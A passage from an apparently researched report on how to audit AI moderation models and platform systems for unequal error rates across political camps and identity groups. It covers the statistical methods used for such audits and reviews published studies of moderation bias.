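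The formula works only for templates that exist for every group. HateCheck has another 132 that don't, mostly testing slurs that a group has reclaimed or slurs with an innocent second meaning. Including them can create a gap between groups. One model that Wang and Song tested wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, and 8 of the model's 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs. Those 8 are still errors, and they would harm Black users. But they are evidence of how the model handles reclaimed slurs, not of whether it treats the same sentence differently when the group changes, so they belong in a separate count. Errors on a political nickname that has no counterpart on the other side should also be counted separately.

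Political pairs are harder to write fairly than they look. A claim can be true of one party and false of the other, and labels that seem equivalent to the auditor, such as "fascist" and "communist", may seem quite unequal to the people called by them. One precaution is to show every pair to members of both camps, without the judge's verdicts, and keep only the pairs that most people in each camp think deserve the same verdict. The auditor should also check the rule itself. HateCheck's written definition of hate speech covers national or ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status, although the suite labels attacks on immigrants as hateful. A judge that followed the definition to the letter would appear to neglect immigrants. Crayton set aside a comparison with a similar problem, in which one prompt allowed a chatbot to answer hypothetically and the other didn't, because better labels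 can't fix a comparison between two different tasks.

Even symmetrical templates are short, explicit sentences with no context, whereas real posts rely on images, irony and changing slang. A judge may also have been trained on a public test suite, which would make its error rates on that suite too low. An auditor can get closer to real use by changing one thing in existing texts. Wang and colleagues measured how much short topic prefixes raised a moderation model's false-positive rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Republican prefix added 1.2 percentage points and a Democratic one added 0.4, each with a standard error of less than 0.2. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is far below a five-point tolerance.

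### A labelled sample of real material

For the second part of the audit, the auditor draws a random sample of real posts attacking each party. Reviewers label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the auditor counts misses and wrong flags for each side. The sample must include posts the judge did not flag, since all the misses are among them.

Medical researchers call failing to do this "verification bias". Doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans looked abnormal, so they rarely find tumours that the scans missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive cases makes a test look better at finding disease than it is, and worse at clearing healthy people.

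A screening example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* applies directly to moderation. Suppose a model reads 500 posts and flags 100. Reviewers check 75 of the flagged posts and find 50 violations, then check 40 of the 400 unflagged posts and find 5. The model caught 50 of the 55 violations they found, so its miss rate appears to be 9%. But the reviewers checked three quarters of the flagged posts and a tenth of the others. If the checked posts are typical of their groups, there are about 67 violations among all the flagged posts and 50 among all the unflagged ones, which makes the miss rate 43%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from an apparent 42% to about 9%.

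If reviewers comparing the two sides check a larger share of the unflagged posts about party B, perhaps because B's supporters complain more, they will find more misses there even if the judge is even-handed. Scaling up each side's counts separately removes this distortion, but the result then depends on very few posts. If the reviewers in the example had found 3 missed violations instead of 5, the estimated miss rate would have been 31%, and with 8 it would have been 55%. According to the rest of the paper's title, the correction methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

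Auditors may prefer to collect difficult posts because those reveal more errors, but a sample chosen this way is poor for measuring error rates. Crayton tested one automatic scorer on a sample enriched with difficult answers and on a balanced sample. For one type of prompt, 67% of the scorer's yes verdicts were right in the enriched sample, compared with 96% in the balanced one.

### Is the gap more than chance?

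Some judges change their verdict when they receive the same text again, so the auditor should send every text several times. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this random variation in their excess measure, then test whether the remaining excess could be due to chance. If a cue such as a fake citation has no effect, a verdict on the altered prompt is just another verdict on the original. The researchers therefore shuffle the two kinds of verdict within each item 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give an excess at least as large as the real one. As a control for notes that assign an answer's author to a social group, they also test a note calling the author a software engineer, which shows how much any added note changes verdicts.

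Random variation makes many mirrored pairs disagree. If a judge overlooks a violating text 10% of the time at random, two mirrored texts will get different verdicts 18% of the time, half of them in each direction. A high share of mismatched pairs is therefore no evidence of favouritism by itself. The auditor has to compare the two directions, and McNemar's test does this. Take 200 mirrored pairs in which both texts break the rule:

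| | Attack on B caught | Attack on B missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A caught | 150 | 28 |
| Attack on A missed | 12 | 10 |

The judge misses 22 attacks on A (11%) and 38 attacks on B (19%). In 160 pairs it gives both texts the same verdict, so those pairs don't help to show which side it favours. If it treats the parties alike, each of the other 40 pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test therefore asks how often 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12. A common approximation, which *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, uses to compare systems, is

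χ² = (|28 − 12| − 1)² ÷ (28 + 12) = 5.6

By chance, this figure would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, called the p-value, is 1.7%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact method too conservative and prefer a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives 1.2%. The auditor then repeats the test on the harmless pairs. If the judge is run several times on each text, each text should enter the test only once, for example with its most frequent verdict, because repeated runs don't add new texts to the sample.

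The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, which in this example is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of gaps compatible with the data) from about 2 to 14 points. If the auditor had set a tolerance of 5 points, the audit would have shown that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the tolerance. Tang and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes. To establish equal treatment, the whole interval would have to lie within the tolerance, so finding no significant gap is not enough.

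Small samples give very wide intervals. Crayton checked a scorer on 288 answers, 48 for each of six types of prompt. The scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the types. The higher rate was 7 errors out of 21, with an interval from 17% to 55% by the Wilson method, which is standard for single proportions. A statistical test could not rule out that all six rates were equal.

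For more complicated quantities, auditors commonly use the bootstrap, which means redrawing the test items at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100. Wang and Song, who had 421 templates, redrew whole templates 2,000 times. Redrawing whole templates matters because seven versions of one sentence are not seven independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to questions on a single subject. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard and judged four of them too small for the test to resolve reliably. That number rose to six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

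An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some gaps by chance. Seven groups, four models and two kinds of error make 56 comparisons, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if every model were even-handed. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 56, the next with 5% divided by 55, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. Lukassen and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Either correction can change a conclusion. The largest of the 15 gaps between Crayton's prompt types was about 32 points, but its p-value after Holm's correction was 16%.

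### How many items are enough?

For two separate samples of equal size, the approximate number of items needed from each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a gap where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 686. Telling 10% from 12.5% would take about 2,500, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Larger gaps are much cheaper to detect. By Crayton's calculation, 292 harmless items per condition are enough to find a ten-point difference between false-positive rates of roughly 20% and 30%.

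The 680 must all be posts that break the rule, because only those can be missed. If one post in ten breaks it, the auditor has to label about 6,800 random posts about each party. If one in a hundred does, the number rises to 68,000. The 6,800 posts would include more than 6,000 harmless ones, far more than the auditor needs to compare false-positive rates of 10% and 15%. A random sample therefore has to be much larger to measure misses well than to measure wrong flags well.

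Mirrored pairs require fewer items because a judge that misses one text of a pair often misses the other. Kotawala's formula for paired data subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the expression in square brackets, where ρ is the correlation between the errors on the two texts. With a correlation of 0.5, telling 10% from 15% takes about 350 pairs instead of 680 items per side. In 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Real posts have no mirrored partner, so this part of the audit still needs the larger, unpaired sample.

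### Correcting the counts of an imperfect judge

Sometimes the aim is to learn how common violations are on each side, or how many of each camp's answers are correct, and the only data are a judge's verdicts. The first section's equation for the flag rate can be solved for the true rate. It is usual to write it with two other terms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge catches, or one minus the miss rate, and specificity is the share of the rest that it correctly passes, or one minus the false-positive rate. Then

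true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose 20% of the posts on each side break the rule, and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 on both sides but a sensitivity of 0.9 on side A and 0.7 on side B.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged by the judge | 22% | 18% |
| Corrected with pooled sensitivity (0.8) | 22.7% | 17.3% |
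| Corrected with each side's own sensitivity | 20% | 20% |

The flags suggest a 4-point gap that doesn't exist, and the pooled correction widens it to 5.3 points. The formula divides the gap by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.75 here, so using the same values for both groups enlarges the false gap instead of removing it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* recommends applying the formula within each group, and using pooled values only where the judge's errors don't differ between groups. An audit for one-sided errors tests whether they differ, so an auditor who uses pooled values is assuming the answer.

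Uncorrected verdicts can distort a real comparison in the same way. Crayton studied how often chatbots make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer gave a rate 9.3 points higher after a follow-up prompt expressing confidence in the chatbot's knowledge than after a neutral one. A separate LLM rater's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

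Shared corrections do much worse when the judge is weak. In a test from Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system compared, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between them.

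Even with a good judge, the auditor only estimates sensitivity and specificity, from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ J²

where p is the share flagged among n texts, θ is the corrected rate, sp and se are specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and violating texts that humans have labelled. In the example above, suppose that humans label 100 of each kind per side and the judge reads an unlimited number of further posts. The corrected rate is then uncertain by about 4 points on side A and 6 on side B, and the gap between them by about 7. So the correction by side gives the right answer on average, but a single audit of this size couldn't rule out a five-point gap. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of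 each kind, using them to work out which kind contributes more uncertainty, and spending the rest of the budget accordingly. In the example, that would mean labelling more harmless posts.

### Using one AI judge to audit another

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may use another AI to supply them, but that AI may make the same mistakes as the judge. Crayton's reference labels came from an LLM, and a second LLM agreed with it on 94 of the 96 answers that both labelled in one audit. As Crayton acknowledges, this agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. In Wang and Song's test, all four models were wrong about the same 26 HateCheck items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about 3 such items. Most of the 26 were insults to individuals, or to groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't cover, and the models called them hate speech. An auditor who used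 the models' consensus as the reference label would have counted none of these errors.

Good agreement with humans doesn't remove the risk either. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw AI scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, false findings were most likely where humans and the AI agreed almost perfectly. Presumably a small systematic error is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is little random noise. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form takes the AI's average score over all the texts and adds the average amount by which human scores exceed the AI's on a random subset that humans have also labelled. An auditor comparing two sides would need such a subset from each.

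Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Fiedler found that a refined version of the method was the most dependable of those tested, but it can still be wrong. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. AI labels can make an audit cheaper, but the auditor still needs human labels from both sides.

### Access to deployed systems

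Anyone can run these tests on a moderation model that its developer has released. Auditing a platform's own system is harder, because outsiders usually can't submit texts to it privately or draw a random sample of its decisions. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes the usual workarounds: scraping public pages, setting up fake accounts, and collecting data from users.

Each of these reveals only part of what the auditor needs. Public pages contain the abuse that a platform failed to remove but not the harmless posts it wrongly removed. An auditor who saves posts early can check later which are gone, but often can't tell whether a model, a human moderator or the author deleted them. Users can supply their removed posts, but people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer, and one camp may have more such people. Fake accounts let the auditor run mirrored tests on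 the live system. However, the auditor would have to publish abuse to run them, and a platform may treat new accounts more strictly than established ones.

Data from the company would be better, but their reliability depends on how the company prepares them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether defendants would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. They compared the estimates an auditor would reach from summary statistics, from individual records with the model's outputs, and from individual records without them. Removing or anonymising information in the individual records could make estimates of a difference between groups unreliable, even though this is one of the simplest tasks in auditing. They also note that synthetic data, which imitate real records, can lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities.

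Summary counts are easier to share safely, because adding a little random noise to protect privacy distorts them relatively little. For an audit of one-sided errors, the most useful totals would be four numbers for each side: violations caught, violations missed, harmless posts flagged and harmless posts passed. They should come from a random sample that includes unflagged posts. But totals can't show whether the company's labels were fair, so an outside auditor would also need to relabel some of the posts.

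Companies have little incentive to allow this. According to Zaccour and colleagues, independent auditors mostly get data on the terms of the organisation they are auditing, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithm because of corporate pressure. The European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to require audits of online platforms. Platforms must anonymise personal data or replace names with codes, unless that would make the research impossible. Zaccour and colleagues find that such audit rules are vague about what form of access auditors should get.

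## Do moderation models apply the same standard to every group?

Researchers usually test this with mirrored sentences about different groups. Most of the models tested this way treat some groups differently from others. Which group is treated worse depends on the model, the kind of error and the groups being compared. Few tests compare a political camp with its opponents.

### Insults to liberals and conservatives

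The best-known political test comes from *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado combined 356 adjectives for bad traits with 19 sentence templates to form insults about different groups, then sent them to OpenAI's moderation system as of January 2023. The system flagged the same insults as hateful more often when they were about liberals than about conservatives, and more often when they were about Democrats than about Republicans. Other templates and adjective lists of 26 to 820 words gave similar results.

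These flag rates are grouped by the side attacked, and they show that the system protected liberals more. Rozado had no reference labels, so the gap doesn't show which kind of error the system made. It missed more attacks on conservatives if the rule covers political insults, or wrongly flagged more attacks on liberals if the rule allows such insults.

The system also flagged insults to women more often than insults to men, and Rozado concluded that it mostly protected groups that the left sees as disadvantaged. That doesn't explain every result, because the system gave little protection to old, poor or less educated people, and few would describe liberals as disadvantaged compared with conservatives.

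Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a much larger test on seven systems, including a newer OpenAI moderation model. They built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a phrase such as "are a plague on society" and, usually, an incitement to anything from protest to extermination. They tested every group with the same 7,668 sentences. Seventeen of the groups were ideological, and the full list includes liberals, conservatives, Democrats, Republicans and insulting names for both camps. However, the analysis focuses on disagreement between systems and does not compare the two camps, so it neither confirms nor refutes Rozado's finding. Civelli and colleagues did compare attacks on the two camps, but mainly to see how partisan personas affected the verdicts.

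In Fasching and Lelkes, the average hate score for identical attacks on "woke people" ranged from 0.417 in OpenAI's moderation model to 0.943 in Mistral's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that range probably reflects how strict the models are overall. Mistral's average across all 125 groups was also 0.943, so it wasn't giving woke people any special protection. Finding out whether a system favours a group requires comparing its scores for different groups. For six of the systems, the paper also gives the average score for the same attacks on Christians.

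| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

All six scored the attacks on Christians higher than those on woke people, and the gap was by far the largest for OpenAI's model. This hardly suggests a lean to the left, but the two groups aren't opposites, and some people belong to both. The gap more likely exists because hate-speech rules usually protect religion and seldom protect ideology. Across all seven systems, the average score was 0.822 for attacks based on sexual orientation, 0.786 for race, 0.737 for religion and 0.557 for ideology.

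These scores are not error rates, and a lower score may sometimes be right. For example, one of the phrases, that the group should go back to where it came from, is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense when aimed at woke people or Lutherans.

Six of the systems also gave a yes-or-no verdict, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the score at which each one starts to flag. The two dedicated moderation models seem to use one cut-off for every group, 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.629 for Mistral's. In the general-purpose LLMs, the cut-off varied by group. Mistral Large began to flag attacks on Christians and woke people at about 0.4, but flagged sentences with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6. This higher cut-off may not give Black people less protection, because the same model produces both the score and the verdict. If it also gives slurs higher scores, it may flag just as many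 of them. A single cut-off can still leave groups unequally protected. OpenAI's average score for attacks on woke people is barely above its cut-off, so many of those attacks presumably went unflagged, while its average for attacks on Christians is twice the cut-off.

Fasching and Lelkes also tested friendly sentences, such as statements that all members of a group are great people. Most systems gave these an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation model and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Fasching and Lelkes call these averages false-positive rates, but an average score doesn't show how many sentences crossed the cut-off. But Mistral's model scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03 or less. The high score may not be an error, because whether praise of the Klan counts as harmless depends on the moderation rule.

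In a more political case, Mistral's moderation model scored praise of "alt-right members" at 0.957, while GPT-4o scored it at zero. Praise of "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across the systems, so Mistral's model must have scored it at about 0.25 or lower, far below its score for praise of the right-wing group. Anyone who considers the alt-right a racist movement will deny that the two groups are comparable.

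### The same comment from a Democrat or a Republican

All of these tests vary the group being discussed. Wang and colleagues instead varied the speaker by adding short introductions to harmless comments, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented". The previous section gave the effect of these introductions on GPT-3.5. The full rates, for three models on the same 5,000 comments, include those for a neutral introduction that named only "someone".

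| False-positive rate | "Someone" | "A Democrat" | "A Republican" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98% | 1.36% | 2.14% |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.56% | 5.74% | 6.62% |

All three models wrongly flagged more comments when they were attributed to a Republican than to a Democrat. The difference was 8 comments in 5,000 for GPT-4, which may be chance, 39 for GPT-3.5 and 44 for Llama-3.1. GPT-3.5 was over one and a half times as likely to flag a harmless comment when it was attributed to a Republican, but no model's gap reached one percentage point.

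Mentioning politics at all may account for part of the effect. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 0.86% of the comments when the introduction named "a politician" with no party, more than when it named a Republican. Wang and colleagues also asked models to imagine who had written the wrongly flagged comments, and in what situation. The models' answers mentioned both parties, but Republicans more than Democrats. This is consistent with the error rates, though an invented scene is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

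The test used one form of introduction, models that are now old, and comments on all kinds of subjects. It contained no rule-breaking comments, so it can't show whether the models apply a lower threshold to Republicans or judge their comments less accurately.

### Attacks on women and immigrants

Wang and Song's test on HateCheck templates, which uses the excess-error measure explained in the previous section, is newer and better controlled. In September 2026 they ran it on four LLMs from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four would have passed the usual validation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful items and the share of harmless items a model gets right, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

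Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women in HateCheck, or about 10%, compared with an average of roughly 1.5% for the same statements about the other six groups. The gap is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 11.2. It was 4.4 points for DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6) and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax showed no clear gap. Hy4's 32 misses are less than 1% of HateCheck's 3,728 items, so they barely affect its overall accuracy.

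Each model also gave a short reason for its verdict. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Wang and Song found 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the women's version and caught at least one other. In 22 of them, its reason for the women's version was that the sentence was personal or didn't target a protected group, while its reason for another group's version cited protected status. The same was true of 9 of the 16 such templates for DeepSeek. These counts are only a rough guide to the cause, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and the researchers sorted the reasons by keyword.

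The models' reading has some merit. "Woman" is an everyday word for a particular person, and "women like you" could come up in an ordinary quarrel more easily than "Muslims like you". If this argument is convincing, some of the templates should be relabelled. But it doesn't justify Hy4's decision to pass "Women are just so sickening". As mentioned in the previous section, all four models also wrongly labelled insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, so Hy4 flags personal abuse that mentions no group but passes abuse of women on the grounds that it is personal.

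Hy4 also missed attacks on immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same attacks on other groups, but for a different reason. It classed "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as a comment on immigration policy. HateCheck labels the sentence hateful, so this counts as a miss, but one side of the immigration debate would consider Hy4's classification correct.

Wrong flags were much more even across groups. Most of the differences disappeared when Wang and Song compared only identical templates. But there were only 96 harmless templates, so a single wrong flag moves a group's rate by about one percentage point, and a gap of a few points could go unnoticed. MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it, at about the same rate for every group. These errors can still hurt one side more if its users more often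 quote the abuse they receive.

These results don't contradict Rozado's finding that OpenAI's system protected women more than men, because HateCheck's test cases have no versions about men, and Wang and Song compared women with six other groups that hate-speech rules typically protect.

### Wrong flags on harmless speech about identity

Audits that use more varied text find larger differences in wrong flags. For *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation services. Most were online comments, and the rest included film plots and summaries of television episodes. For each of nine groups, they divided the false-positive rate on text about that group by the rate on all text, so a ratio of 2 means that text about the group is wrongly flagged at twice the overall rate. Text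 about a group isn't necessarily written by its members or aimed at them.

Wrong flags aren't limited to text about minorities. On the comments, OpenAI's system had its highest ratio, 2.2, for text about non-Christian religions, but Llama Guard and Claude (using Anthropic's moderation instructions) had their highest ratios, 2.3 and 2.0, for text about white people. On the set made up mostly of plots and summaries, Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless texts about men, compared with 8% of all harmless texts.

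Some of these gaps must come from what the texts say; for example, films about men may contain more shootings. Proebsting and colleagues could check this with one dataset that puts different identity words into the same phrases. Claude's ratio was 5.2 for white people and 0.8 for non-white people, so it wrongly flagged the same harmless phrases about six times as often when they mentioned white people. OpenAI had trained its system on phrases of this kind, and it wrongly flagged almost none of them for most groups. But its ratio was still 3.6 for LGBT people and 1.8 for straight people, so the training had not worked for sexual orientation.

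The researchers also read 50 of each service's wrongly flagged texts from the comment datasets. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's, but that may only be because the comments were full of politics. The counts don't show whether political comments were more likely to be wrongly flagged, because that also depends on how common they were among all the harmless texts. Nor do they show whether the errors were one-sided, since the researchers did not sort the political comments by camp.

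In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. In one experiment, they replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. The versions naming marginalised groups mostly scored higher, and the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The exceptions were mostly sentences about Latino people, which often scored lower than the same sentences about white people.

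The training data probably contribute a lot to this. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for one of these groups were labelled as hate speech. A model trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of hate speech. It will then flag many harmless sentences that contain the word and miss hate speech that doesn't.

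The same moderation service can err in opposite directions on different material. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset in which most of the hate is veiled, and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, whose posts are blunter, it missed 21% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones. If one camp's supporters write bluntly and the other's write in hints, a service like this will remove many harmless posts by the first camp and leave up most of the abuse by the second, even without any political bias.

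Whether a message gets removed can also depend on whether it contains slurs. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent over 107,000 comments through chats they had set up on the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got past Twitch's automatic moderation. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, the system removed all of them. Such a system protects a group better if its enemies use well-known slurs. A general word list would contain few slurs against most political camps.

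Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied guardrails, the moderation models that screen what chatbots receive and write. Llama Guard flagged 38% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those describing people as cisgender. It also flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. Two other guardrails showed the same pattern. All the sentences came from ordinary web text that older content filters had already flagged. The gaps don't show unequal error rates, because more of the sentences about women, for example, may really have been sexual.

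Two students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding what to delete from training data, not what a chatbot may write, so the 91% shouldn't be read as a general rate of wrong flags. One sentence that all three guardrails flagged accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. A reviewer objected that removing it would mean losing a political point of view. The flag could be a one-sided error, but nobody tested a matching accusation against Republicans.

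### When the rule lists who is protected

Hate-speech rules usually protect a list of characteristics. HateCheck's definition includes sex, religion, race, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity, but not immigration status or political affiliation. Such a list is one reason even an error-free judge can produce lopsided removals.

Suppose two camps each write 200 abusive posts. Side A aims 120 at trans people, 70 at immigrants and 10 at the other party's voters. Side B aims 10 at trans people, 50 at evangelical Christians and 140 at the other party's voters. A judge that follows the rule perfectly will remove these numbers:

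| Characteristics the rule protects | Removed from side A | Removed from side B |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck's list | 120 | 60 |
| The same list plus immigration status | 190 | 60 |
| Both of these plus political affiliation | 200 | 200 |

If the reference labels follow the rule, the judge's error rates are zero in every row. Side A loses the same number of posts as side B, twice as many, or three times as many, depending only on which list is used.

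Such a gap is an error if the rule treats the two groups alike, and a policy if the rule distinguishes between them. HateCheck's definition names sex, so a judge that applies it and still misses more attacks on women is making errors. A judge that allows attacks on immigrants may be applying the definition correctly, in which case anyone who thinks immigrants deserve protection should object to the definition. A rule that lists protected characteristics covers political affiliation for both liberals and conservatives or for neither, so a gap like the one Rozado found would be an error either way.

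Researchers disagree about whether a rule should treat opposing groups, such as men and women, alike. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as discrimination that denies its targets equal opportunities and rights, and they treat the majority group as a baseline for comparison. On that view, an insult to men may not be equivalent to the same insult to women. Rozado considers most such differences in treatment deeply contrary to liberal democratic values. Auditors can measure the difference in treatment, but the measurement can't show which view is right.

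A platform could reasonably leave political affiliation off the list of protected groups. Voters need to be able to attack parties harshly, and a rule that protected party supporters as strongly as religious believers would restrict a good deal of ordinary argument. But leaving it off gives less protection to people who are abused for their politics, especially those on the side whose opponents more often use political insults. A platform that makes this choice should publish how many posts the rule removes from each side, separately from the judge's error rates.

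A choice is harder to defend when nobody has written it down. Fasching and Lelkes asked the LLMs to rate each text "for hate speech" without defining the term, so the models relied on whatever definition they had learned in training. Their lower scores for attacks on ideological groups might reflect a policy that their developers intended or a pattern learned from the data. Users can't tell which, and they have no rule to appeal to.

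### Does a definition in the prompt help?

Stating the rule in the prompt did not clearly fix the problem. When Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition included, Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed. Neither reduction was statistically significant, though the confidence intervals are consistent with a real improvement of up to about four points. DeepSeek still classed a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, but called the same threat hate speech for the other six groups.

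The definition made Hy4 worse at catching attacks on immigrants. Its excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a significant change, and it allowed 13 attacks it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that the definition doesn't list immigrants. The definition also did little in Hy4 for a group it does name. These results cover only one model and one definition, and a more specific instruction might do better, such as one stating that an insult to "women like you" counts as an attack on women.

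A check of overall agreement would not have caught the change, because Hy4's 13 new misses were only 0.4% of the 2,947 texts. A shift that small hardly affects an agreement score, even when all of it falls on one group. Fasching and Lelkes found that each LLM's verdicts on 1,000 sentences stayed highly consistent across ten prompts, some of which included a definition of hate speech, but such consistency does not rule out a shift this small.

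Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers wouldn't close the gaps either. Wang and Song found that the models were about as confident in their errors on one group as on another, and 84% of MiniMax's errors had a stated confidence of at least 90%. An operator who changes a rule or a prompt therefore has to retest each group separately, including groups the change wasn't meant to affect.

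## Do platforms' automated systems wrongly remove one side's posts more often?

Outsiders can see that a post was removed or an account suspended, but they usually can't tell whether the decision was a mistake, whether software made it, or what the platform failed to catch. Most of the evidence about deployed systems therefore consists of removal counts, company averages and single incidents. The best evidence of one-sided errors comes from a review with access to a platform's own records, and it concerns Arabic and Hebrew posts, not American political parties.

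### Suspensions after the 2020 US election

American conservatives have long complained that social networks punish them more than liberals. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues found this pattern on Twitter, now X. The study followed 9,000 people who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half using #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

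The suspension rates for each side include both deserved and mistaken suspensions. To see whether the two groups had behaved differently, the researchers looked at the news links each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

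CSMaP raised the objection that the fact-checkers may themselves be biased. Mosleh's team anticipated this and also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats, and the fourfold gap remained. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the Trump group still shared far more low-quality news when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The balanced panel also gave the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* relatively high ratings, so it wasn't simply marking down right-leaning outlets.

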